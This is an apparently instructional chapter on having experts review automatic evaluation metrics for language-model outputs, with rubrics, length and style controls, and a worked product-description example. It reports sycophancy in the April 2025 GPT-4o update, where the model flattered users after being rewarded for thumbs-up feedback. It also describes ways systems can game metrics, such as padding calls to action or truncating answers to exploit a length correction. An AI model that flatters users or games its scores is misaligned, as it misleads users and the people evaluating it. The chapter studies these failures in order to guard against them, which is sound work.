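Each automatic check leaves a question for people, such as which edits make an output worse or which groups of users ought to differ. To answer it, a reviewer needs knowledge that the scores and labels don't contain. The product-description run offers an example of each kind:

- Which direction a metric should have. A copywriter knows that buyers of a spare part want a short description and buyers of a sofa want a longer one, so a single sign for length would be wrong for one of them.
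- How the data came about. The 100 descriptions come from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of a tool called EvalGen. Two of the researchers graded them all, and they wanted nothing negative in a description, even for a product with bad reviews, because it could cost sales. A reviewer who knows this will read the positive weight on avoiding a product's weaknesses as the graders' own rule, which may have little to do with what buyers want.
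- Whether a metric can rise while quality stays the same. Anyone can add "Order now" to any description in a second.
- What is missing. None of the five metrics mainly checks whether the facts about the product are right, and a regression cannot give weight to a metric that nobody proposed.
- What is unacceptable even if raters like it. An invented discount might well earn a thumbs up, but no shop could print it.

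### What clinicians noticed in hospital data

The best-known example of such knowledge comes from a 1990s project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes, that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The correlation was real, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma faster and more aggressively, often in intensive care, so more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

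The team gave up accuracy because of what the doctors knew about how the data came about. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.) The team chose logistic regression anyway, because nobody could see what else the network had learned. Experts can catch an error of this kind, but we can't tell from this case how many they miss.

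In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) compared clinicians' judgments of risk with actual death rates. They trained a model on 24,508 intensive-care cases with 17 variables each. The model produced 126 rules, each of which picks out a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score. Without seeing the actual death rates, fifteen clinicians rated on a five-point scale whether each group was more or less likely to die than patients in general. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules separately by the clinicians' ratings and by actual mortality, and examined the rules where the two rankings differed most.

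One gap between clinicians' ratings and the data revealed a miscoded variable. A patient on a breathing tube can't be tested for responsiveness, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible coma score, which normally indicates grave illness. Mortality among these patients was 19%, compared with 28% for patients without a tube who scored below 8. Clinicians rated the low scorers as if they were all in a deep coma, and so expected more deaths than the data contained.

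The other fault involved blood oxygen, which was missing for 54% of patients. The gaps had been filled with the average. Two of the model's rules had cut-offs just above that average, so they selected only patients with real measurements, about 60% of whom were on a breathing tube. The model had therefore used a healthy reading as a proxy for being on a ventilator. A high oxygen value is a good sign, and among patients who had one, 4.6% of those without a tube died, much as the clinicians expected, compared with 13% of those with a tube.

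The researchers used the clinicians' ratings to decide where to look for these faults, but the clinicians did not find the faults themselves. Two other researchers had already pointed out the problem with the filled-in values.

Gennatas and colleagues also blamed the clinicians more often than the data when the two disagreed. They examined the twelve rules with the largest gaps and traced three to the two faults in the data. They attributed the other nine to clinicians misjudging the risk, for example by overrating the danger of being over 80 and underrating that of poor kidney or liver results. Three of these nine also involve low coma scores, so the miscoding may explain part of those gaps. Deleting every rule the clinicians disputed would have removed a good deal of sound information.

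When the researchers removed disputed rules, the effect depended on the test data. Predictions got worse on other patients from the same database. On recoded records of the same patients and on patients from the following four years, predictions improved, and a model without the most disputed rules needed about 400 training cases instead of 800 to reach its best performance. Performance fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement.

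A team that tests an expert's deletions on held-out labels from the same source may mistake good deletions for errors, because a spurious metric still predicts those labels. The benefit appears only when the data change, as they do when someone optimises a system. However, all the patients in the study came from one hospital, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would hold elsewhere.

### Choosing metrics and weighting them

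The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which variables matter and judging whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but poor at combining them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared expert judgements with simple sums. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of 111 graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with their teachers' later ratings. Adding up three standardised facts about each student with equal weights raised the correlation to 0.48. Regression weights did worse than equal weights, with a correlation of 0.38 on students outside the fitting sample.

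Only admitted students could get later ratings, so the comparison left out the applicants the committee judged weakest and probably made its judgment look worse than it was. But the result for equal weights agrees with the translation tests of Winata and colleagues, where fitting the weights brought almost no improvement.

The five metrics from the product-description run show why. Their fitted weights range from 0.0653 to 0.1144. If the metrics are uncorrelated, the correlation between an equally weighted score and the fitted one is

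Σ*w* / (√5 × √Σ*w*²) = 0.432 / 0.442 = 0.98

so replacing the fitted weights with equal ones would hardly change which descriptions come out on top. Other changes to the equally weighted score do more damage:

| Score | Correlation with the fitted score, metrics uncorrelated | Correlation with the fitted score, every pair at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Equal weights plus one random metric | 0.89 | 0.95 |
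| Equal weights, weakest metric reversed | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Equal weights, strongest metric reversed | 0.46 | 0.74 |

Experts who spend an hour debating whether clarity should have a weight of 0.10 or 0.07 are therefore mostly wasting their time, whereas giving a single metric the wrong sign can ruin the score. The exceptions are metrics that should have zero weight or that need an absolute limit, because there the experts are deciding whether the metric belongs in the sum at all.

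### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that relied on a flawed set of metrics. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward for responses that got a thumbs up from users. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

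OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the evaluation and A/B test results, launched, and later called this the wrong decision.

The expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the model, but sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their hands-on testing. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for the model prohibited it, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured it.

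In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and argues that researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings. With so many numbers, they can easily assume that the numbers cover everything. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

That policy will hold back some harmless updates, and nobody outside the company can estimate how many. The case became famous because the testers' unease turned out to be justified, and there is no published count of updates that felt slightly off but proved harmless. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists what remains undisclosed, including the benchmarks and thresholds that OpenAI used and any internal reports of sycophantic behaviour. Without those records, outsiders can't tell how often the testers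 are right.

### Seeing patterns that are not there

Experience can also create false beliefs about which signs go with which outcomes. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations*, Chapman and Chapman (1967) studied a test in which psychiatric patients draw a person. Clinicians reported that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research had not supported this. The Chapmans randomly paired drawings with descriptions of patients' symptoms and showed them to students. The students reported the same link between eyes and suspicion, because the two ideas go together in ordinary language. In a 1969 study with inkblots, such illusory correlations also kept observers from noticing real correlations that the Chapmans had built into the material.

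Experts can easily reject a random number as a metric, but spurious metrics written by an LLM are harder to spot. Those that survive a filter nearly always sound plausible, since the LLM wrote them to explain why some outputs did better. A copywriter who believes that good copy ends with a call to action will see a positive weight on the "Order now" metric and take it as confirmation.

Showing people how a model works doesn't reliably help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 people use a model to estimate New York apartment prices. Some saw the model's variables and weights, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra numbers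 distracted them. The participants weren't estate agents, so professionals might have done better.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models that relied on a known false cue and tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal it. These included highlighting the parts of an input that mattered most and listing the most influential training examples. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Highlighting also sometimes suggested a false cue in models that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without a spurious cue and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, stated in its full title, that some "may be effective". But a team reviewing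 a metric set can't make that comparison, because it has no version without the false cue.

An AutoMetrics report, with its weights, correlations and judges' reasoning, resembles the materials in these experiments. Readers will probably see a judge's reasoning as a sensible discussion of clarity unless they already suspect that the judge favours markdown, in which case they can look for evidence of that there.

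This seems at odds with the clinicians who helped to expose two faults in a hospital database, but their task was different. Gennatas and colleagues asked them about patients, a subject they knew, and hid the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's answer and relied on them to object. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason, but the contrast is a good argument for asking experts what they expect before they see any weights.

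### Criteria that shift during grading

Experts' standards can also change while they are applying them. EvalGen is a tool that suggests evaluation criteria, has the user grade some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and writes automatic checks that match the grades. In the EvalGen study, nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it on the simple task of extracting the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets.

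Grading outputs changed what people wanted from them, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they required only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also twice graded an output as bad despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

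Some of the drift in reviewers' standards comes from learning. People often can't list everything they care about until they have seen it go wrong, and a participant who started by grading found rules that were absent from the prompt. But reviewers can also lower a standard because the model keeps missing it, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the grades alone. For example, if a trip planner always leaves out travel times between sights, its reviewers could stop expecting them.

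Either kind harms a regression that pools all the labels. Suppose a metric has a 0.4 correlation with labels given under the new standard and none with labels given under the old one. If half of the labels come from each period, and the grades keep the same average and spread, the pooled correlation is 0.2. With 80 labels, a correlation that weak can drop a useful metric out of the top five.

Experts also disagree with each other. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three Google engineers decide whether 52 automatic bug fixes were valid. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When each engineer used a self-written rubric, kappa was 0.31. When two engineers shared a rubric, it was between 0.53 and 0.84. When an engineer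 judged the same fixes again with a colleague's rubric, kappa between their first and second verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. The criteria therefore mattered at least as much as the person, and a metric set approved by one expert may reflect a good deal of that expert's taste.

### Criteria written or edited by people

Despite these faults, experts' criteria may still be better than generated ones. The closest comparison to pruning a metric set is again in the EvalGen study, which tested EvalGen, with criteria the researchers had chosen, against SPADE, a fully automatic tool. On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, EvalGen's three checks did exactly as well as SPADE's five.

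That only weakly supports Ryan and colleagues' advice. The researchers who chose the criteria had also graded the outputs, so their criteria were already more likely to match the grades. The two tools also select checks differently, and the study didn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the human choice.

A much larger difference comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, whose experiment is the source of the 27% gain that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports. (The gain is in percentage points.) For each pair of responses, annotators wrote a rubric after reading only the instruction. LLM judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. These are the percentages of correct choices:

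| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The stronger models judge better than the weaker ones when given no rubric, but they gain only two or three points from writing their own. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics, compared with 58.0% using its own full rubric.

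In the examples, the human rubrics accounted for requests that couldn't be met as written, and the generated rubrics didn't. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into another query language, which can't realistically be done. The human rubric required the response to admit this. The generated one required particular software libraries and coverage of "all cases", so it favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated one rewarded correct arithmetic with a made-up rate.

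Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. In many of them, the worse response is better formatted, sounds more confident, or is at least one and a half times as long as the better one. The gap on ordinary outputs is probably smaller. But training a system against a score creates these same conditions, because the system produces more and more outputs that look better than they are.

Models show a similar weakness in medicine. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated rubrics with human-written ones and found that models given no examples captured some of the general intent but missed the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria.

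Editing a rubric takes less work than writing one from scratch. In the main part of their study, Shi and colleagues had engineers review 50 rubrics that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted, each for a different bug. The engineers changed 44 of them. In 31 rubrics they removed needless requirements, such as "changes must be minimal", and in ten they loosened requirements that would accept only a copy of the known fix. Nine contained factual errors. With the edited rubrics, an LLM judge's agreement with human verdicts on 115 fixes rose from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.57, and the share of valid fixes it accepted rose from 66% to 93%.

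The human raters had used the edited rubrics too, so part of that improvement only reflects the judge and the raters using the same criteria. Reviewers deleted something from 39 rubrics but added something to only three. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that generated rubrics missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria. The drafts at Google may have had fewer gaps, because the model was given the correct fix and followed a template that engineers had designed. But reviewers may also find it easier to delete a bad criterion than to notice a missing one. If so, experts who only review a finished metric set will be better at removing bad metrics than at adding missing ones.

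The main evidence on the other side comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trained a small model on medical questions and scored it with doctors' rubrics. The model scored 34.8% when trained on human-written rubrics, 32.0% on rubrics an LLM generated without a reference answer, and 35.9% on rubrics an LLM generated with one. The top two scores are too close to rank. It seems that an expert can contribute almost as much by supplying a good answer, from which a model works out the criteria, as by writing the criteria.

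Expert rubrics are also a flawed standard. *Rubricon* excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks from its test data because the expert criteria were vague or hedged and required inconsistent levels of numerical precision. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, answers written by experts did not score highly on the experts' own rubrics. Zhang and colleagues found that 10.1% of human-written criteria fell into the lowest category for necessity, compared with 17.9% of model-generated ones.

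### Language models as reviewers

A direct test would be to plant spurious metrics in a set and count how many an LLM and an expert each find. The nearest experiments ask LLMs which variables matter in an ordinary regression. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave models only a description of the task, such as predicting heart failure, and the names of the variables, such as "blood pressure". The variables the models picked predicted about as well as those chosen by the LASSO, a standard method that uses the data.

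Models are worse at estimating how much a variable matters. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) prompted two models for the expected weight of each variable and used these weights as a starting point for regressions with few observations. This helped on six of 18 outside problems and hurt on four. When they replaced the variable names with labels such as "feature 1" and "feature 2", the models returned weights at or near zero, so any contribution the models made came from the names.

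Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, found that starting weights from LLMs helped on four of five datasets when the test population differed from the training population, for example in region or age. The weights reduced the error by up to 7.9%. The researchers traced the benefit to the LLMs' knowledge of each variable by running control tests in which they flipped the weights' signs at random or shuffled the weights among the variables. They also cite earlier work in which LLMs often got the direction of an effect right but had badly calibrated confidence in it, which is close to what Dawes said of people.

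Much of the error that Zou and Liu found arose because the models gave a variable's effect on its own when asked for its weight with the others held constant. In the earlier example of clarity and readability, an LLM would presumably predict a positive weight for readability, but least squares correctly gives it −0.28. The sign an LLM predicts is therefore a fair check on one-component PLS, which also treats each metric separately, but it can make correct weights in an ordinary regression look wrong.

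Asking more models doesn't help much. Zou and Liu found that the errors were correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, both within one company's model and across two companies' models. By the design-effect formula, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.95), or 1.05 independent ones. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem when a model rewrote rubrics to be clearer. LLM judges agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people didn't improve.

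Better models still won't be able to tell what a metric rewards from its name alone. As with importance weights, the name "clarity" doesn't show that the judge gives markdown higher scores. Human experts who see only names have the same problem. Both models and experts would need to look at outputs with surprisingly high or low scores.

LLMs look more useful for suggesting what to test. In *UNMASK* (2026), a model reads unlabelled training texts and lists surface patterns that recur but aren't logically needed for the task. It writes short code to detect each pattern, and later steps edit the texts to test whether a classifier depends on it. A team working on product descriptions could use this method to list patterns to check, probably including closing phrases and heavy formatting.

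*Rubricon* uses an LLM to delete criteria that an evasive or weak response could satisfy, alongside a filter similar to RRD's. Together they removed about four of 31 criteria per rubric and raised the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408. After a second round, the correlation reached 0.428, the best of the six methods compared, but the resulting rankings still differ greatly from how experts rank the same responses. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review the result.

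Whether a model can stand in for an expert therefore depends on which of the five kinds of knowledge the team needs:

| What the reviewer has to know | Can an LLM supply it? |
|---|---|
| Direction of a metric | Usually, for familiar properties and one metric at a time |
| How the data came about | Only if someone has written it down and includes it in the prompt |
| Whether the metric can rise without quality | It can suggest ways to do so, which the team then has to test on real outputs |
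| What is missing | In part, and better with an expert's answer to work from |
| What is unacceptable | It can apply a rule, but someone accountable has to set it |

Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap on safety questions (the last row). Gemini-3-Flash, acting as the judge, chose the right response 25.3% of the time with a generated rubric and 91.3% of the time with a human one. The human rubrics stated when a model should refuse, a rule the judge could follow but the generated rubrics had left out.

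## Running an expert review and deciding what to do with each metric

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing a metric set, so the one below is a proposal. Most of its steps address mistakes that researchers have observed in experts or in metrics. Reviewing five metrics should take each reviewer about an afternoon.

### The steps of a review

Reviewers should know the work and should not have built the metrics. Someone who wrote a "clarity" rubric remembers what it was meant to measure and will tend to assume the scores measure that. For product descriptions, a sensible group would be a copywriter, someone who handles returns and complaints, and a consumer-protection lawyer.

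They should work separately until the last step. Suppose each of three reviewers catches a spurious metric 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 10% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Spurious metrics flagged | Sound metrics flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of three objects | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of three object | 65% | 3% |

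A single objection is therefore a good reason to look closer but a poor reason to delete. (Real reviewers share some of their blind spots, so three of them are worth less than this.)

Before seeing any metric, the reviewers grade about 20 outputs and write down what made each one good or bad. This keeps the existing metrics from shaping their idea of quality. In the *Who Validates the Validators?* user study, one participant who had started by choosing criteria said the tool should force everyone to read at least 20 examples first.

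Next, the reviewers get each metric's name and definition, but not its weight or its correlation with the labels. They record whether better outputs should score higher, lower or about the same, or whether there is a best range. They have to make this prediction first because people can usually think of a reason for a positive or negative relationship once they have seen it.

They read the full rubric only after that, along with the scores and the judge's reasoning on about a dozen outputs: four that scored high, four that scored low and four where the score and the human label disagree most. They should form their own opinion of each output before looking at its score. They need the full rubric because a title such as "cultural and local integration" doesn't show that the text underneath mentions KFC at Christmas.

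At least two of the surprises should be outputs that scored well although people disliked them. Reviewers may not look for these on their own. Of the nine participants in the same study, eight searched their results for outputs that had failed a check, and only one searched for bad outputs that had passed. Optimisation tends to produce more bad outputs that pass.

The reviewers then ask of each metric how a lazy or dishonest system could raise it without doing better work. One of the airline metrics that Ryan and colleagues generated scores how well the assistant hands difficult cases to human staff. Its top level requires a transfer in every case that needs one and also when the customer's intent is unclear, but does not mention unnecessary transfers. An assistant could therefore score well by passing on every awkward call. (The assistant they optimised did improve, so this is a weakness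 in the rubric and not a fault anyone observed.)

The reviewers find missing metrics by comparing the metric set with the lists they wrote at the start. People seem to find it easier to delete a bad criterion than to notice a missing one, and a list written in advance makes the gaps visible.

Finally, the reviewers meet, discuss the metrics they disagree about and record each decision with its reasons, including the arguments of anyone who was outvoted. Without the reasons, a colleague who later finds that a deleted metric improves the correlation will probably put it back. The record should also name the model behind each judge. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model perform worse when another model runs them, so the reviewers should look at the scored outputs again if the judge model changes.

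### Planting metrics that measure nothing

A team can measure how well its reviewers detect spurious metrics by adding some it knows are spurious. This is a suggestion, not an established practice, although software testers have long planted bugs to measure how well their tests catch them.

A good planted metric has a plausible title and rubric, because a column of random numbers would be too easy to spot. The team shuffles the metric's scores among the outputs and has an LLM write reasoning to justify each one. Reviewers who read only the rubric will approve the metric, but those who read the scored outputs should notice that the scores don't fit. Another kind of planted metric is titled "clarity" but has a rubric that mostly gives points for headings and bullet points.

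The team also needs a few metrics it has good reason to trust, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted bad metric. The reviewers should know that some metrics are planted, but not which ones. The team has to remove the planted metrics before fitting the final weights.

A few planted metrics give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch spurious ones. If reviewers catch four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 28% to 99%. With 16 out of 20, it runs from 56% to 94%, but 20 planted metrics would take far longer to review than the metric set itself. A small team can learn little more than whether its reviewers miss nearly all spurious metrics. Pooling the results of several reviews, each with a few planted metrics, would give a better estimate.

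### The possible decisions

| Decision | What speaks for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The reviewers predicted its direction, and nobody found a cheap way to raise it | A sound check of whether an itinerary is feasible |
| Drop | It measures nothing that matters, and better wording would not help | A detector for "Order now" |
| Reverse | Its scale runs backwards | Reading grade level, when easier text is better |
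| Rewrite the rubric | The idea is sound, but the score levels reward something else | The travel rubric with its Japanese details |
| Merge | Two metrics move together, and the reviewers cannot say how they differ | The two judges of local content in travel plans |
| Use as a control variable | It influences the labels but is not part of quality | Length, in many tasks |
| Use as a guardrail metric | Falling below some level is unacceptable, and rising above it brings little benefit | Missing safety warnings |

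Reversing a metric's scale helps only when the scale runs in the wrong direction. ParaScoreFree's scale already runs in the intended direction, so multiplying it by −1 and refitting would only change its weight from −1.61 to +1.61 and leave the composite score unchanged. Flipping the weight by hand would contradict the ratings without explaining them. It would be safer to leave ParaScoreFree out and add a guardrail on lost meaning.

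To merge two metrics, a team can average their z-scores and refit. Under one-component PLS, this stops the same idea from counting twice.

A weighted sum lets a system make up for a loss on any metric with gains on others. In the product-description score, a fall of one standard deviation on the lowest-weighted metric lowers the score by 0.0653, and a rise of 0.57 standard deviations on formatting offsets it. That trade is acceptable for a slightly dull call to action, but not for an invented discount. A guardrail prevents the trade because the team rejects any version that breaks the limit, however good its composite score.

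A team has to check many outputs to verify a strict limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of descriptions contain an invented discount, it has to check about 300 descriptions and find no invented discounts.

### Control variables

A control variable takes part in fitting the weights but stays out of the composite score. Suppose two judges, A and B, both correlate at 0.5 with the labels and at 0.3 with each other. Length correlates at 0.4 with the labels, at 0.6 with judge B and not at all with judge A. Ordinary least squares gives these weights:

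| | Judge A | Judge B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length left out of the fit | 0.38 | 0.38 | – |
| Length included in the fit | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.28, then discarded |

Adding length to the regression lowers judge B's weight, because much of its correlation with the labels came from length. This reduces the composite's bias toward longer outputs but doesn't remove it, since judge B still tends to score them higher. An output one standard deviation longer than average now gets a composite score 0.12 higher on average, compared with 0.23 before.

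This does not work with one-component PLS, which calculates each metric's weight separately and so gives the two judges equal weights either way. A team that uses AutoMetrics would first have to subtract the part that length predicts from the labels and from every metric. If the team then restandardised what remains, PLS would give judge B about 65% of judge A's weight.

#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

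The best-known controls date from 2024, when LLM judges had a strong, well-documented preference for long answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and scored the model by its win rate. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

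Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on model *m* against baseline *b* for instruction *x*:

P(*m* wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the answers, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction.

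After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

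The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Evaluators may therefore need to check how a system could exploit a control variable, as they would with any other metric.

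#### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows its visitors answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by their votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the site, added four style features to the ranking formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖ*z*ₖ)

Here β is a model's strength, *z*ₖ is the difference between the answers on style feature *k*, and γₖ is that feature's effect. Each difference is (*f*_A − *f*_B) / (*f*_A + *f*_B), then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before scaling) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

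Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

The ranks depended on which features the regression controlled for:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
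|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS pointed out that this does not prove that style caused the votes. An answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, in which case controlling for length removes some of the credit for its accuracy.

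#### How researchers use controls now

Such adjustments have since become common in rankings based on human votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the Chatbot Arena controls, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in its ranking method. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, October 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a French arena. Its full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. The study could not cleanly separate the effects of length, bold text and lists, because the three tend to occur together.

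They also adjusted for variety of vocabulary, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. It is debatable whether varied vocabulary is presentation or good writing. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, similarly counts the presence of citations as style, though a doctor may well consider a source part of the substance. The reviewers can't settle such questions by regression, so they have to decide which features to control for.

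Researchers also check whether length could explain a result. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), on answering questions about code, tested whether LLM judges were more generous than people towards long answers. The gap between the judges' scores and people's scores correlated with length at only 0.18. *SAGA* (2026), on training models for Nordic languages, separated out the pairs in which its method's output was the same length as or shorter than the original model's. When Icelandic speakers had a preference, they chose the method's output 77% of the time on those pairs, compared with 78% on all pairs. This makes length an unlikely explanation for their preference, but *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) warns that matching outputs by length only selects a subset of them and doesn't show what would happen if length had no effect.

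All of these methods need length to vary within each version. If one version of a product writer always writes 100 words and the other always writes 300, a regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the version. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) says that AlpacaEval did not check for this, and suggests asking models for shorter or longer answers where the natural variation is too small.

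### A review of the product-description metrics

Ryan and colleagues did not put their metric set for product descriptions through an expert review, so this example illustrates how one might go. All five metrics have positive weights. The lowest weight, 0.0653, is for avoidance of weaknesses, which penalizes hedging language as well as mentions of flaws such as "may clog pores".

The metric predicts the labels because the two graders wanted nothing negative in a description. According to *Who Validates the Validators?*, the graders approved 51 of the 100 descriptions and listed including bad reviews as a common fault. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote the descriptions, was also instructed not to mention the product's weaknesses. When AutoMetrics used an LLM to identify what separated the good descriptions from the bad ones, it found the same rule.

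A sign filter would keep this metric because its weight is positive, and the stronger statistical checks would pass it because its association with the grades is real.

A consumer-protection expert would instead start by asking whether the description misleads anyone. Under US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, as summarised in the Federal Register (2016), an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect their decisions. The FTC says that not all omissions are deceptive, but that a seller can deceive by leaving out information that a claim needs in order not to mislead, or by staying silent when silence itself implies something false.

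Suppose a face cream can clog pores. A description that omits the warning and calls the cream "suitable for every skin type" would very likely worry the expert. A description that omits the warning but makes no claim about skin types is harder to judge. If the description omits only a complaint about a stiff lid, nobody will mind. The metric credits all three omissions equally. It also credits the removal of hedges, which could turn "may reduce redness" into "reduces redness", even though the brief forbids overpromising.

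The copywriter could reply, correctly, that no shop fills its product pages with complaints. The expert can agree, because the expert's objection concerns only the drawbacks that a buyer needs to know about.

Reading the full rubrics would also show that the customer-review rubric gives its lowest score both to descriptions that include negative feedback and to those that invent quotations. If the warning about pores came from a customer, deleting the quotation could raise both metrics. Their combined weight is 0.14, more than that of formatting.

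| Metric | What the reviewers might find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting compliance (0.1144) | A description either follows the required format or doesn't | Guardrail |
| LLM judge that works from rated examples (0.1022) | It has no stated criterion, and its examples carry the graders' rule about weaknesses | Leave out until experts have regraded the examples |
| Strength of the call to action (0.0752) | Its model phrase promises "seasonal savings", whether or not there is a sale | Rewrite: any offer must appear in the product data |
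| Use of customer reviews (0.0747) | An honest quotation with a reservation scores as low as a fake one | Rewrite the lowest level |
| Avoidance of weaknesses (0.0653) | It rewards leaving out warnings that buyers need | Drop, and add a guardrail for such warnings |

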